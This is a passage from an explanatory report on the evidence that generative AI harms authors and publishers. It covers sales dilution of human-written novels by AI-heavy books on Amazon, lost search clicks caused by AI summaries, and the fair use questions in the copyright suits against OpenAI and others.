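Suppose authors release 100 novels every quarter, and each novel earns $10,000 in its first quarter and $2,000 in every quarter after that. By the thirteenth quarter, which corresponds to early 2026, 1,300 novels are on sale. The 100 new ones earn $1 million and the 1,200 older ones earn $2.4 million, for an average of about $2,600 per novel. Since the first quarter, the number of novels on sale has risen 13-fold and total revenue 3.4-fold. Average revenue per novel has therefore fallen by 74%, even though each novel has earned as much as earlier ones did at the same age.

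The sample also excludes older novels and nearly all novels from traditional publishers. AI-heavy novels' 20% share of sales therefore applies only to recent self-published genre fiction, and their share of all fiction sales was almost certainly much smaller.

### Comparing launches with launches

Chakrabarty and colleagues avoid the aging problem in a second comparison of novels from different years, which gives each novel the same amount of time to sell. They count only pre-orders and sales in the 90 days after release. The table shows average launch revenue per title, for titles that sold at least one copy.

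| Novels, by passages flagged | Released 2023 | Released 2024 | Released 2025 | Released January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All novels | $20,134 | $22,076 | $17,312 | $13,176 |
| None flagged | $23,877 | $24,316 | $19,739 | $15,524 |
| Up to 25% flagged | $16,911 | $20,182 | $19,218 | $11,590 |
| AI-heavy | $5,776 | $11,135 | $11,576 | $11,487 |

The most important row is the one for novels with no flagged passages. The average for all novels could fall simply because low-earning AI books joined the sample, even if no human author lost a sale. The unflagged novels also earned 17% less in 2025 than in 2023. Copies sold per title fell by 27%, from 5,282 to 3,844, while the average price rose from $4.52 to $5.14. The 2026 figure is even lower, but it covers only one quarter, so it isn't comparable with full years.

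Median launch revenue for unflagged novels fell by about 5%, from $6,640 to $6,334, which is much less than the fall in the average. Most of the drop in the average must therefore have come from novels that earned more than the median. The average still fell by 16% when the researchers limited the influence of the top and bottom 1%, so a few missing blockbusters don't explain the drop. Chhabria expected dilution to hurt obscure authors most. In this sample, the drop was larger among the more successful self-published novels, though few of their authors are famous.

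The drop was probably larger than the data show, for two reasons. The sales records begin in January 2023, so they omit earlier pre-orders for novels released early that year. Novels from 2026 also had only months to reach the minimum sales rank for inclusion, compared with three years for novels from 2023, so it was harder for them to qualify.

The dollar figures are less reliable than the counts of copies. The researchers calculated revenue by multiplying copies by price, but the data don't separate purchases from loans through Kindle Unlimited, whose members pay Amazon a monthly fee instead of the price of each book. The figures also include Amazon's share of what readers spent, so they don't measure what authors earned.

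### Could the detector be wrong?

Pangram's developer reports that the tool wrongly flags 0.04% of human-written texts. But a novel contains many passages, and each could be wrongly flagged. If Pangram splits a novel into 300 passages and makes errors at random at that rate, a wholly human novel has about an 11% chance of getting at least one false flag. Some of the novels in the middle group may therefore contain no AI text.

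Random errors would almost never put a human-written novel in the AI-heavy group, because the program would have to wrongly flag more than 75 of its 300 passages. An unusual style might cause repeated false flags, though. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI book witch hunt* (2026) recounts a dispute over a popular novel that the study's method reportedly flagged as partly AI-written. The novelist denies using AI, and many readers defended her. A computer scientist told *The Atlantic* that it was "almost statistically impossible" for an entirely human book to score 60%, as this one reportedly did. If Pangram had misclassified a few such books, the result for unflagged novels would barely change.

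Missed AI books are a bigger threat to that result. They would sit among the unflagged novels and pull down the average, which would make it seem that human authors were earning less. The researchers calculated how many there would have to be. If human-written novels had really held steady at $23,877, and the missed AI books earned $11,576 each like other AI-heavy novels from 2025, then the share of missed books needed to bring the average down to $19,739 is:

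(23,877 − 19,739) ÷ (23,877 − 11,576) ≈ 34%

Even if the AI novels that Pangram missed earned nothing, they would have to make up 17% of the unflagged novels. The researchers consider this impossible because Pangram missed only 0.14% of AI texts in its developer's tests.

That miss rate is too low for authors who try to avoid detection. In an earlier experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, Pangram caught 97% of the passages written by ordinary chatbots, but only 3% of those written by models fine-tuned on a single author's books. The Amazon study used a newer version of Pangram, which may do better. It is still hard to believe that AI wrote a third of the 2025 novels that appeared to be human-written. But if it wrote a tenth of them, that would account for about 30% of the drop.

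### Did AI cause the drop?

Chakrabarty and colleagues compared genres because there was no bookshop identical to Amazon but without AI books to use as a control. For each genre, the table shows the change in launch revenue for unflagged novels between 2023 and 2025, and the share of the top 25 sales ranks that AI-heavy novels held in early 2026. The researchers ranked only the novels in their sample.

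| Genre | Change in launch revenue, unflagged novels | AI-heavy share of top ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Fantasy, supernatural and horror | +35% | 6% |
| Sports romance | −19% | 13% |
| General romance | −8% | 16% |
| Science fiction, adventure and dystopian | −4% | 16% |
| Speculative and adventure romance | −36% | 20% |
| General and contemporary fiction | −38% | 22% |
| Crime and suspense romance | −35% | 24% |
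| Mystery, thriller and crime | −37% | 34% |

In the four genres where AI-heavy novels held at least a fifth of the top ranks, unflagged novels lost 35% to 38% of their launch revenue. They did considerably better in the other four. This is the study's best evidence that AI books took sales from human authors, because there is no obvious reason a general slump in ebook sales would be worse in the genres where AI had spread most.

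Eight genres are a very small sample, however, and tastes may have changed for unrelated reasons. Fantasy novels gained 35% while speculative romance, a group that includes fantasy romance, lost 36%. Readers moving from speculative romance to fantasy could explain both figures, even if AI had no effect. The share of top ranks held by AI-heavy novels is also a poor measure of exposure to AI, because it can rise when human novels lose readers for some other reason, even if AI-heavy novels sell no more copies than before.

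The same problem affects another of the study's results. Across genres and months, the share of top ranks held by unflagged novels fell from 88% where AI-heavy novels were rarest to 63% where they were most common. Each genre has only 25 top ranks, so every AI-heavy novel that enters them pushes another book out. This would happen even if total sales were growing and the displaced novel sold as many copies as before.

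The figures for 2024 are another reason for caution. Average launch revenue rose that year for all three groups of novels, even though AI text was spreading quickly. The researchers attribute the rise to a market-wide change in supply or demand. An opposite change could have lowered revenue in 2025.

The authors in each group also change from year to year. If a successful novelist started using AI in 2025, her new book would not be counted in the unflagged group, and that group's average would fall even if no author had lost readers. Reimers and Waldfogel found that less successful authors are more likely to adopt AI, which should instead raise the average for those who don't. Still, launch revenue for AI-heavy novels doubled between 2023 and 2025, and this may be partly because better authors started using AI. Following the same authors from year to year would show whether their own earnings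 fell.

Chakrabarty suggested to *Fortune* that AI books might do harm even if few people want them, because they fill Amazon's search results and lists of related books, and a little-known author's novel may not appear. Amazon limits self-publishing authors to three new titles a day, which still allows more than a thousand a year. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers had no access to Amazon's search results, recommendations or advertising, so they could not test it.

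The source of the data also matters, because large publishers would benefit from evidence of dilution. The researchers have published their code, but the publisher's terms forbid releasing the sales records, so outsiders can't check them. Chakrabarty is also an expert for the authors suing OpenAI, who dropped the study from their case in October 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026). These interests don't make the results wrong, and the researchers chose the novels without knowing which contained AI text. But another team should repeat the study with records from Amazon, which has exact figures for its own sales.

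### Readers gained, but did authors lose?

Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books have benefited readers. They compared the consumer surplus (the value readers get from books beyond what they pay for them) from each year's actual new releases with the surplus from the same list without AI books. By this measure, AI books raised consumer surplus by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. These gains were small considering that the number of releases had tripled.

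A gain for readers is compatible with a loss for authors. The economists don't report what AI books cost human authors, but their model implies a loss. When AI books account for a share *a* of all reading of new releases, human-written books keep approximately this fraction of the readers they would otherwise have had:

(1 − *a*)^σ

The number σ describes what people give up to read an AI book. If σ is 0, they would not otherwise have been reading a new book, and human authors lose nothing. If σ is close to 1, nearly all of them would have read another new book. The economists used 0.443, and their surplus figure for 2025 implies that *a* was about 12%. Human-written books therefore kept 0.88^0.443, or about 95%, of their readers. The other values of σ that the economists tried give losses of about 3% and 9%.

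These losses are calculated from an assumption about how readers behave, not from observed sales. Reimers and Waldfogel took their main value of σ from their 2021 research on book reviews, which predates the surge in AI books. Their model also assumes that human authors would have released the same books if AI had not existed.

The economists also found, reassuringly, that AI has not displaced established authors. They collected every book released since 2008 in eight narrow categories, including economics, world history and mysteries with women detectives. Authors who had started publishing between 2010 and 2022 kept up their output until mid-2023 and increased it from 2024 onward. But the economists did not measure income. A novelist who earns less from each book may write more of them to make up the difference, and some established authors now use AI themselves.

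The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, but they still disagree on one point. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the average readership of human-written books stayed roughly constant, while Chakrabarty and colleagues found that unflagged novels sold 27% fewer copies each.

The studies' results may differ partly because they covered different books. Reimers and Waldfogel sampled everything from cookbooks to test guides, including titles that sold almost nothing. Ratings are also only a rough guide to sales. In an older set of ebooks, the correlation between the two was about 0.4 a month after release and 0.6 after seven months, where 1 is a perfect match.

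The choice of average probably matters too. Reimers and Waldfogel averaged the logarithms of the ratings, so their result reflects a typical book more than a few bestsellers. In the Amazon sales data, the typical unflagged novel lost only about 5% of its launch revenue, a change that would be hard to detect in monthly averages of ratings. The two studies could therefore both be right if most human-written books did about as well as before while the better-selling self-published novels earned less.

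### What people choose when they don't know who wrote it

AI books can take readers from human authors only if readers find at least some of those books acceptable. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared human and AI passages in an experiment, which tests this more directly than sales data can. Chatbots and 28 trained writers imitated 50 authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, using the same instructions and 20 sample passages by each author.

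The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers judged the results in 10,920 blind comparisons, and no writer judged their own work. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage, before and after the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on works by 30 of the authors. The percentages for chatbots without fine-tuning are calculated from the odds ratios that the researchers report.

| Judges and question | Chatbots without fine-tuning | ChatGPT fine-tuned on the author |
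|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers: better written? | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written? | 57% | 70% |

When judging style, trained writers chose the fine-tuned model's passage slightly less than three times as often as the human one, 74% to 26%. The odds ratio, 8.16, is larger because it divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ratio of the two percentages.

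Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing habits that trained readers dislike, such as heavy use of clichés. Judges preferred the fine-tuned model's writing more than half the time for 28 of the 30 authors, so the result did not depend on a few who are easy to imitate.

General readers liked the AI passages more than the trained writers did, which is bad news for novelists, because most book buyers have no training in creative writing. But the general readers hardly agreed on which passages were better written, so their preference may be weak enough that a familiar author's name or a friend's recommendation could easily outweigh it. In a *New York Times* quiz that the researchers cite, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages, a much narrower margin.

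The human writers in the experiment were also imitating famous authors, so it shows that readers often prefer a machine's imitation of Han Kang to a graduate student's, but not that they prefer it to a novel by Han Kang. The result is more relevant to new authors trying to enter a genre than to the famous ones whose style the models copied. The passages were also short, so the experiment didn't test whether a model could hold a reader's interest for 300 pages.

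Cost may matter more than quality. The trained writers would charge about $25,000 for a 100,000-word manuscript. A fine-tuned model produces the same amount of unedited text for a median of $81. At that price, a publisher of AI books can make money from titles that sell too few copies to support a human author.

### Pictures and writers' other work

The evidence of displacement is stronger for images than for books, as Reimers and Waldfogel acknowledge in their review of earlier research. They cite a 2025 study by Goldberg and Lam of a large marketplace for stock images, the generic pictures that companies buy for websites and advertisements. AI tools brought in new sellers and more varied images but sharply reduced the output of images made without AI. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) found that established creators of anime and manga-style art produced less after AI image generators became available.

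Stock images may be easier to replace than books. Someone who needs a picture of an office meeting seldom cares who made it, whereas readers often follow a particular novelist or series. Self-published romances and thrillers probably fall in between, because many of their readers want a steady supply of similar stories. These studies also measured people's output rather than their earnings, and image generators differ from the language models at issue in the authors' lawsuits.

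Peukert and colleagues (2024) found that creators of stock images cut their output when they learned that their work was being used to train AI. These creators may be reacting to the training itself rather than to lost sales. That wouldn't be market dilution, but it would still matter for copyright, which exists to encourage people to create.

The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that many novelists in its study said AI had already reduced their income. Most authors can't live on their novels alone, and generative AI is reducing the copywriting and translation work that many depend on. Some novelists in the study had also found books on Amazon under their names that they had not written.

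These accounts show losses that sales data on novels can't capture, but not how large those losses are. They also describe several kinds of harm. A novelist who loses a translation job to a chatbot has lost income because of AI, but her novel may be selling as well as before, and the fourth fair use factor concerns the market for the copied work. A fake book under her name deceives her readers whether or not a developer trained on her real books.

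### From AI books to the books used in training

An author suing a developer has to connect the damage to the copying of her own books. Many of the books in the lawsuits are older titles from traditional publishers, and no study has shown whether such books have lost sales to AI. The Amazon novel sample contains only books released since 2023, almost all of them self-published. It does not include Bartz's novel *The Lost Night*, which Anthropic had downloaded by 2021.

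The novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied may have lost sales to books written with AI models without having been used to train those models. A novel published in 2025 can't have helped train a model released in 2024, so its author has no claim over that training even if she lost sales to books written with the model.

Researchers can rarely tell which model produced a particular book, so it is hard to attribute the damage to one company. Reimers and Waldfogel cite an April 2025 survey of 1,229 authors, in which 45% used AI to assist with their work, and 85% of those users used ChatGPT. This suggests that OpenAI's models contributed to many AI-made books, but the survey covered all kinds of assistance, not only writing the text.

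It is harder to tell what would have happened if developers had trained without copyrighted books. Chakrabarty and colleagues compare sales before and after AI books spread, and Reimers and Waldfogel compare a market with AI books to one without them. Both comparisons measure the effect of the technology as a whole, so they don't show how many of the AI-heavy novels would exist, or how well they would sell, if the models had learned only from licensed and public-domain text.

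Chakrabarty and colleagues come closest to this question by looking for rare expressions in the bestselling novels of their sample. They counted an expression as rare if it was at least five words long and appeared in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a large collection of web pages. One example is "The question circled his mind like a vulture". Rare expressions made up 41.6% of the text in the 200 top-earning AI-heavy novels, 37.2% in the 200 top-earning unflagged novels and 19.1% in 200 novels that had won or been nominated for literary prizes. AI-heavy novels with more of these expressions also tended to earn more.

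This could mean that AI books sell partly because models reuse memorable language from the novels they trained on. But the unflagged novels scored almost as high, so stock phrases of genre fiction, which human authors also repeat, may account for much of the overlap. The researchers stress that they can't trace any passage to a particular book. Copyright also rarely protects a five-word phrase, and a model could have learned the same phrasing from licensed romances.

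## Have AI answers taken readers from news sites and reference works?

A newspaper or an encyclopedia loses a visit when an AI product answers the reader's question first, and researchers have measured that loss more directly than lost book sales. In a randomized experiment, people clicked through to websites almost 40% less often when Google showed an AI summary. But the strongest evidence concerns products that fetch pages when somebody asks a question, so little can be inferred from it about the effect of training.

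### How a site loses a visit

Suppose a local newspaper reports that the town council voted five to four to close a library, and a resident wants to know how the vote went.

A reader with a question about a council vote might ask a chatbot that answers from its training alone. This works only if the vote took place before the developer gathered the training data and enough people wrote about it for the model to learn about it, which is unlikely for a council vote.

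She might instead ask a chatbot that uses retrieval. It fetches the newspaper's article and writes an answer from it.

Or she might type her question into Google, which may place an AI summary, called an AI Overview, above the usual links. These summaries also rely on retrieval, but the resident sees them without choosing to ask an AI, on the page that used to send readers to the newspaper.

Training alone can take a reader from a site only when the model answers without fetching a page. If Google had never trained a model on a newspaper's articles, its search engine could still fetch the paper's report of a vote and summarize it. A publisher that proves it lost visits to AI Overviews therefore hasn't proved that training on its articles harmed it. Encyclopedias are more exposed to harm from training than newspapers are, because a model can learn the date of a famous battle from thousands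 of pages and give it without a search.

### Nobody owns the result of a vote

The five-to-four result is a fact, so a chatbot may report it in its own words. If the resident wanted only the result, the newspaper has lost a visit, even though the chatbot's answer probably does not infringe copyright.

An AI answer may infringe copyright if it follows a news article too closely. In *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), the Second Circuit ruled against a company that sold English abstracts of Japanese business news, because most of the abstracts followed the articles' structure and wording as well as their facts.

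Retrieval also copies the article, so the developer needs a defense even if the answer contains only facts from it. A court would have to decide whether the lost visit counts as market harm under the fourth fair use factor. In the Google Books case, the court disregarded sales lost because snippets supplied facts, which suggests that the lost visit doesn't count. None of the traffic studies separates visits lost to copied wording from visits lost to facts, so their figures are an upper limit on the harm that might count under copyright law.

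### An experiment with hidden summaries

The best evidence comes from Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and paid them to install an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group saw Google as usual. For the second, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the links up to fill the gap. More than 95% of the people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure. The extension sent the third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, but so many of them quit or got around the redirect that the researchers treat those results as exploratory.

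Google generated a summary for about 42% of searches. The table compares the group that saw the summaries with the group that didn't.

| | Ordinary Google | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other sites per search, where Google generated a summary | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click, where Google generated a summary | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks to other sites per search, where it generated none | 0.63 | 0.66 |

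The summaries cut clicks by 38% on the searches where they appeared. The last row is a check on the method, because the extension had no summaries to hide on those searches, and the two groups behaved alike. People made about as many searches with summaries as without, so they didn't make up for the missing clicks by searching more. Judging by these figures, Google sent out roughly 16% fewer clicks across all searches than it would have without AI Overviews. After a June 2026 revision, PPC Land gave the reduction on affected searches as 39.8%.

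Nearly all of the effect on clicks came from summaries at the top of the page. When Google put the summary lower down, people clicked as often as they did without one. But Google chooses the position, and it may put summaries at the top for the questions that are easiest to answer in a few sentences.

Google has said that the clicks it still sends are higher in quality. Agarwal and Sen's later article in ProMarket reports no difference in how long people stayed on the sites they visited or how quickly they left. People who lost the summaries also rated their searches as highly as those who kept them. These ratings are relevant to fair use because courts may weigh the public benefit of a use against its harm. But they come from a survey of people who mostly hadn't noticed that the summaries were missing, so they can't rule out that the summaries saved people time.

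The experiment is strong evidence about desktop users over two weeks. It counted clicks to websites of every kind, so newspapers' loss could be larger or smaller than 38%.

### Wikipedia before and after the summaries

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, studied a single large site, Wikipedia, over a longer period. Google made AI Overviews part of ordinary search in the United States in May 2024 but didn't start doing so in the European Union until 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while readers of the German and French editions are mostly in Europe. The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected group.

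One study compared 499,927 English articles with their German versions. Before AI Overviews launched, the English articles averaged 4,222 visits a month from search engines. From May to December 2024 they averaged 3,559, a fall of 15.7%. Visits to the German versions also fell, from 624 to 557, or 10.8%. If visits to the English articles had fallen by the same percentage, the average would have been about 3,764. The actual figure is 5.45% lower, which is the estimated effect of AI Overviews. A separate comparison with 530,873 French articles gives an estimate of 4.82%.

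A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the effect look three times as large. Anyone who attributes a site's whole fall in traffic to AI without a comparison group makes the same mistake.

The estimated loss is about 100 million visits a month. Wikipedia carries no advertising, but the researchers calculate that a site with ordinary display ads would earn about $9 to $31 per thousand page views, so a loss on that scale would cost it $0.9 million to $3.1 million a month. Neither this study nor the experiment measured the effect on subscriptions, which may matter more to a newspaper.

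The result depends on English and German traffic otherwise moving in step. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan could still rule out a zero effect if the editions drifted apart after May by up to 40% of the largest change seen before the launch, which isn't a wide margin. Their data also start only in December 2023, so they couldn't check whether English Wikipedia always loses more readers than the German edition in summer, when American students are on a long vacation. However, a comparison with Japanese articles also showed a fall, of 16.5% over a shorter period.

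The 5% loss for Wikipedia is compatible with the 38% loss in the experiment because the two figures cover different searches. The experiment's figure covers only searches that produced a summary. The Wikipedia figure also includes searches that produced none, readers in countries that didn't have the feature yet, and users of other search engines. Google showed summaries for only some queries in 2024 and kept changing the rules for when they appeared. If Wikipedia's whole loss came from American readers, it would be about 13% of their visits.

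### When chatbots answered from memory

ChatGPT couldn't search the web in its first months, so its effect on other sites in that period came from training alone. A 2024 study by Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, with similar sites in Russia and China, where people had less access to ChatGPT. It found that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release. The site lost contributions as well as visits, because programmers who asked ChatGPT no longer posted their questions where others could read the answers.

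Stack Overflow's loss of traffic is the clearest sign that a model can replace a site without fetching anything from it. But it doesn't show that training on Stack Overflow caused the loss. The model had also learned from manuals and published code, and nobody has compared it with one trained on everything except Stack Overflow. The loss is also hard to treat as harm to a copyright owner, because the site generally doesn't own the copyright in its answers. The people who write the answers keep the rights and release their work under a free license.

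The early evidence for Wikipedia is mixed. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a 2025 study in which Lyu and colleagues looked at recently created, popular articles. The articles most similar to what ChatGPT would write on the same subject lost more readers after ChatGPT launched than the others did. Lyu and colleagues found weaker evidence that people also edited those articles less.

Padilla, Lam, Hollenbeck and Lambrecht found no loss for Wikipedia in 2023. They followed 2,041 Americans who had started using a chatbot every week and compared them with people who hadn't started yet, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. For about five months the new users searched as much as before. Then their use of ordinary search engines fell by 21.7% in all. They still searched for websites by name but asked the search engine fewer questions.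 The 500 largest sites lost no significant traffic, while the small sites that make up the bottom quarter of all web traffic lost 41.8%.

Some of those chatbots could already search the web in 2023, so even this figure mixes what they learned in training with what they found by searching. By 2026 the two are even harder to separate, because a chatbot may use both in one answer.

### What publishers and Google report

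Publishers' own figures show much larger declines than the Wikipedia estimate. Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review, and the company cut 21% of its staff. The share of visits to *The New York Times* that came from search engines fell from almost 44% in 2022 to 36.5% in April 2025. Columbia Journalism Review's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025) cites an estimate by the web traffic tracking company Similarweb that search traffic worldwide had fallen 15% in a year.

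These losses may all be real, but none of the figures has a comparison group. Business Insider's decline is measured from seven months before ChatGPT came out and two years before AI Overviews reached all American users. The *Times* figure is search's share, which also shrinks if more readers open the app or come for the puzzles. Another much-quoted figure, that 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a website, includes searches by people who only wanted a phone number or the weather. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, half of the searches without a summary also ended without a click.

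Google's head of search, Liz Reid, wrote in August 2025 that total clicks from search were "relatively stable" and that reports of large declines relied on "flawed methodologies". Digiday reports that the company also calls many claims about search traffic "highly incomplete". The total could be stable even if newspapers are losing many clicks, because clicks may have moved from news sites to forums and shops. A stable total also doesn't show that AI Overviews have no effect, because clicks should have risen if people search more every year.

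Pew Research Center, which belongs to neither side, tracked almost 70,000 searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary link in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of those without. Pew didn't hide summaries from anyone, so the gap could reflect the kinds of question that produce summaries rather than an effect of the summaries. In the later experiment, when researchers hid the summaries, people clicked links nearly as often in searches that would have shown one as in other searches, which suggests that the summaries caused most of the difference.

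The most careful study of newspapers, *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025, revised April 2026), followed the websites of 30 American newspaper publishers. Total visits dropped moderately in early 2023, but the decline was among readers who typed in the address or used a bookmark. Visits from search engines held steady until May 2024 and then fell as well.

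The timing of the drop in traffic fits AI Overviews, but Google both expanded AI Overviews and changed how it ranks pages in August 2024, so monthly traffic totals can't separate the two effects. The earlier drop in direct visits is even harder to attribute to search, and people may have been tired of the news or getting it from social media. Zhao and Berman found no sign that publishers had cut hiring of editors and writers more than hiring for other jobs.

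Something besides AI summaries is probably reducing clicks from search too. One marketing firm, Seer Interactive, found that clicks per search fell 41% in a year even on queries that produced no AI Overview, and nobody has established why.

### Counting people and bots

AI companies' crawlers also visit websites, and some are disguised as human readers, which can hide a loss of real ones. In spring 2025 Wikipedia appeared to be gaining readers, until the Wikimedia Foundation improved its bot detection and found that much of the new traffic was automated. On the corrected count, human page views were about 8% lower than a year earlier. The foundation blamed both generative AI and social media, where many younger people now look things up.

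The opposite error is also possible. When a site starts blocking crawlers, its traffic may fall even though no reader has left. Zhao and Berman therefore checked their results against Comscore's records of what a panel of American households viewed.

### Do AI products send readers back?

Google argues that its AI summaries help publishers because they contain links. Earlier research partly supports this. Spanish newspapers lost visitors when Google News shut down in Spain, so its headlines had evidently brought them more readers than they diverted. But an AI summary, unlike a headline, may leave the reader with no reason to click. Agarwal and Sen report that links inside AI Overviews supplied only about 8% of all clicks.

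Chatbots send fewer people to other websites than search engines do. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), a study of household browsing records, found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another site, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. The gap is partly due to people using ChatGPT for tasks such as writing an email or fixing code, for which they would never have visited a website. But a session may contain several questions, so ChatGPT's rate per question is even lower. Households also made fewer ordinary searches after they started using ChatGPT, so even a site that ChatGPT sends many visitors to can lose visits overall.

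Ad-supported sites got a smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's, while reference and technical sites got a larger share. Reddit may have gained from AI Overviews: according to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues found more comments and commenters in Reddit communities after exposure to them. Reddit had less search traffic to lose because it seldom topped the ordinary results, and it is one of the sources AI Overviews cite most.

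One result suggests that newspapers also benefit from AI products. Zhao and Berman found that about three-quarters of the publishers they followed had blocked AI crawlers, mostly from mid-2023 onward. In the six weeks after a publisher blocked them, its traffic fell about 7% relative to publishers that hadn't. An earlier version of the paper put the loss at 23%, according to PPC Land.

Even the smaller figure is doubtful. Chatbots sent newspapers very few readers in 2023, so it is hard to see how blocking them could have cut visits by 7% within weeks. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the newspapers that blocked them less often, so fewer people thought of visiting those newspapers. In the household panel, which excludes bots, the estimate was about the same size but not statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect also became statistically indistinguishable from zero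 after about 20 weeks.

### Wikimedia's middle position

The Wikimedia Foundation set out its position on training and retrieval in a brief for the OpenAI litigation that supports neither side. *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) describes the brief in detail. The foundation filed its request on October 29, 2026. Judge Sidney Stein accepted it on November 6 along with 55 others, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026), but this doesn't mean that he agrees with any of them.

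The foundation argues that training the models behind ChatGPT was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely wasn't. It also says that scraping a page (copying it from a website with software) shouldn't count as a "use" at all, so a court would look only at what the developer did with the page afterwards. News publishers want to hold OpenAI liable for the scraping itself, so the foundation sides with the company on this point.

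The Wikimedia Foundation's reasons for taking a middle position in the lawsuit between the New York Times and OpenAI are partly practical. Wikipedia's volunteers use language models to spot vandalism and copied text, and a ban on training could take those tools away. But volunteers also need newspapers and books to cite. The A.V. Club's *Wikipedia chooses the middle ground in New York Times and OpenAI lawsuit* quotes the foundation's warning, in a blog post, that blanket fair use could lead to "a more closed web" with fewer such sources.

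Wikipedia's license lets anyone reproduce its text free of charge, even commercially, provided they credit it and share any adapted version on the same terms. Folha de S.Paulo's *Wikipédia defende meio-termo em disputa judicial entre New York Times e OpenAI* (2026) reports the Wikimedia Foundation's complaint that services such as ChatGPT reproduce text without necessarily meeting these conditions. If retrieval is fair use, a chatbot's operator can ignore both. The foundation isn't asking for a fee, but it also fears losing visitors, some of whom would have become editors.

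The distinction matches how the products work and places the legal risk where a reader is most likely to receive protected text. It would do less to protect traffic to the source sites. If a chatbot credited Wikipedia with a link, as the license requires, the experiment suggests that few people would follow it. A chatbot could also restate an article's facts in new words, which would create no obligation to Wikipedia for the answer itself.

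### The suits over retrieval

Publishers have sued several companies over AI search. Dow Jones, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, and the *New York Post* sued Perplexity in October 2024. Perplexity's search engine answers questions in prose, and the company had invited users to "skip the links". The publishers object to the copies of their articles in its index and to answers that repeat them. In August 2025 Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the case or move it to California, without ruling on fair use. *The New York Times* filed a similar suit against Perplexity in December 2025.

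Encyclopaedia Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster have sued over both kinds of copying, starting with Perplexity in September 2025. In March 2026 they sued OpenAI for training on about 100,000 articles, according to ScatterAI's *Encyclopedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster Sue OpenAI for Training on ~100,000 Copyrighted Articles* (2026). Their evidence of lost visits should be easier to use against Perplexity. Against OpenAI, they would have to show how much of the loss came from training on their articles, even though a model could have learned most of the same facts elsewhere.

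The most useful ruling so far for publishers came in a suit by fourteen of them, including Condé Nast and *The Atlantic*, against Cohere, a Canadian AI company. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon refused Cohere's request to dismiss the claims about summaries that didn't copy articles word for word. She found that the publishers had plausibly alleged that some summaries followed the articles' expression closely enough to infringe. The publishers still have to prove that allegation, and she didn't decide whether such summaries would be fair use.

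The cases against Perplexity and Cohere are in New York, where judges must follow the Second Circuit. Its *TVEyes* decision helps the publishers when an answer reproduces an article, while the Google Books decision helps the developers when an answer gives only facts or short fragments. A retrieval product that tells people the news has a purpose much closer to a newspaper's than a general-purpose model does, so its developer has a harder case on the first fair use factor than Meta or Anthropic had.

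Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google over AI Overviews in September 2025. Like the homework-help company Chegg, which had sued that February, it relies mainly on antitrust law rather than copyright. Penske argues that Google forces publishers to supply material for its summaries as a condition of appearing in search results. Agarwal and Sen's experiment would help prove the lost clicks but, as they acknowledge, not the antitrust violation. Penske's claim doesn't depend on who owns the words in a summary, so if it succeeds, a publisher might recover damages even for visits lost to summaries that contain only facts.

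## What is the court in the OpenAI litigation being asked to decide?

The litigation against OpenAI combines claims by newspapers and novelists, and covers both training and retrieval. In September 2026, the copyright owners and the defendants, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, each asked Judge Sidney Stein of the federal trial court in Manhattan for summary judgment. Stein had not ruled on fair use by late November. Both sides have given him far more evidence about market harm than the judge in *Kadrey* had, but many of the figures are redacted from the public record.

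### Ten million articles and about two hundred books

The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a judicial panel combined a dozen such cases and sent them to Stein, as Hendrix recounts. The suits remain legally separate, and a case from another district ordinarily goes back there if it needs a trial.

Five groups of news publishers are suing: the *Times*, the owners of the *New York Daily News* and seven other papers, the technology and health publisher Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting, and The Intercept. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, the *Times* alone is suing over 6,030,928 articles published between 1928 and 2024. OpenAI says the publishers' experts think it trained on only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million articles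 in the case.

The publishers want Stein to rule that statutory damages are counted per article rather than per newspaper issue. If he found infringement of every *Times* article, the minimum of $750 each would total about $4.5 billion. If damages were counted per issue, the minimum would total about $27 million, because a daily paper prints about 35,000 issues in 97 years.

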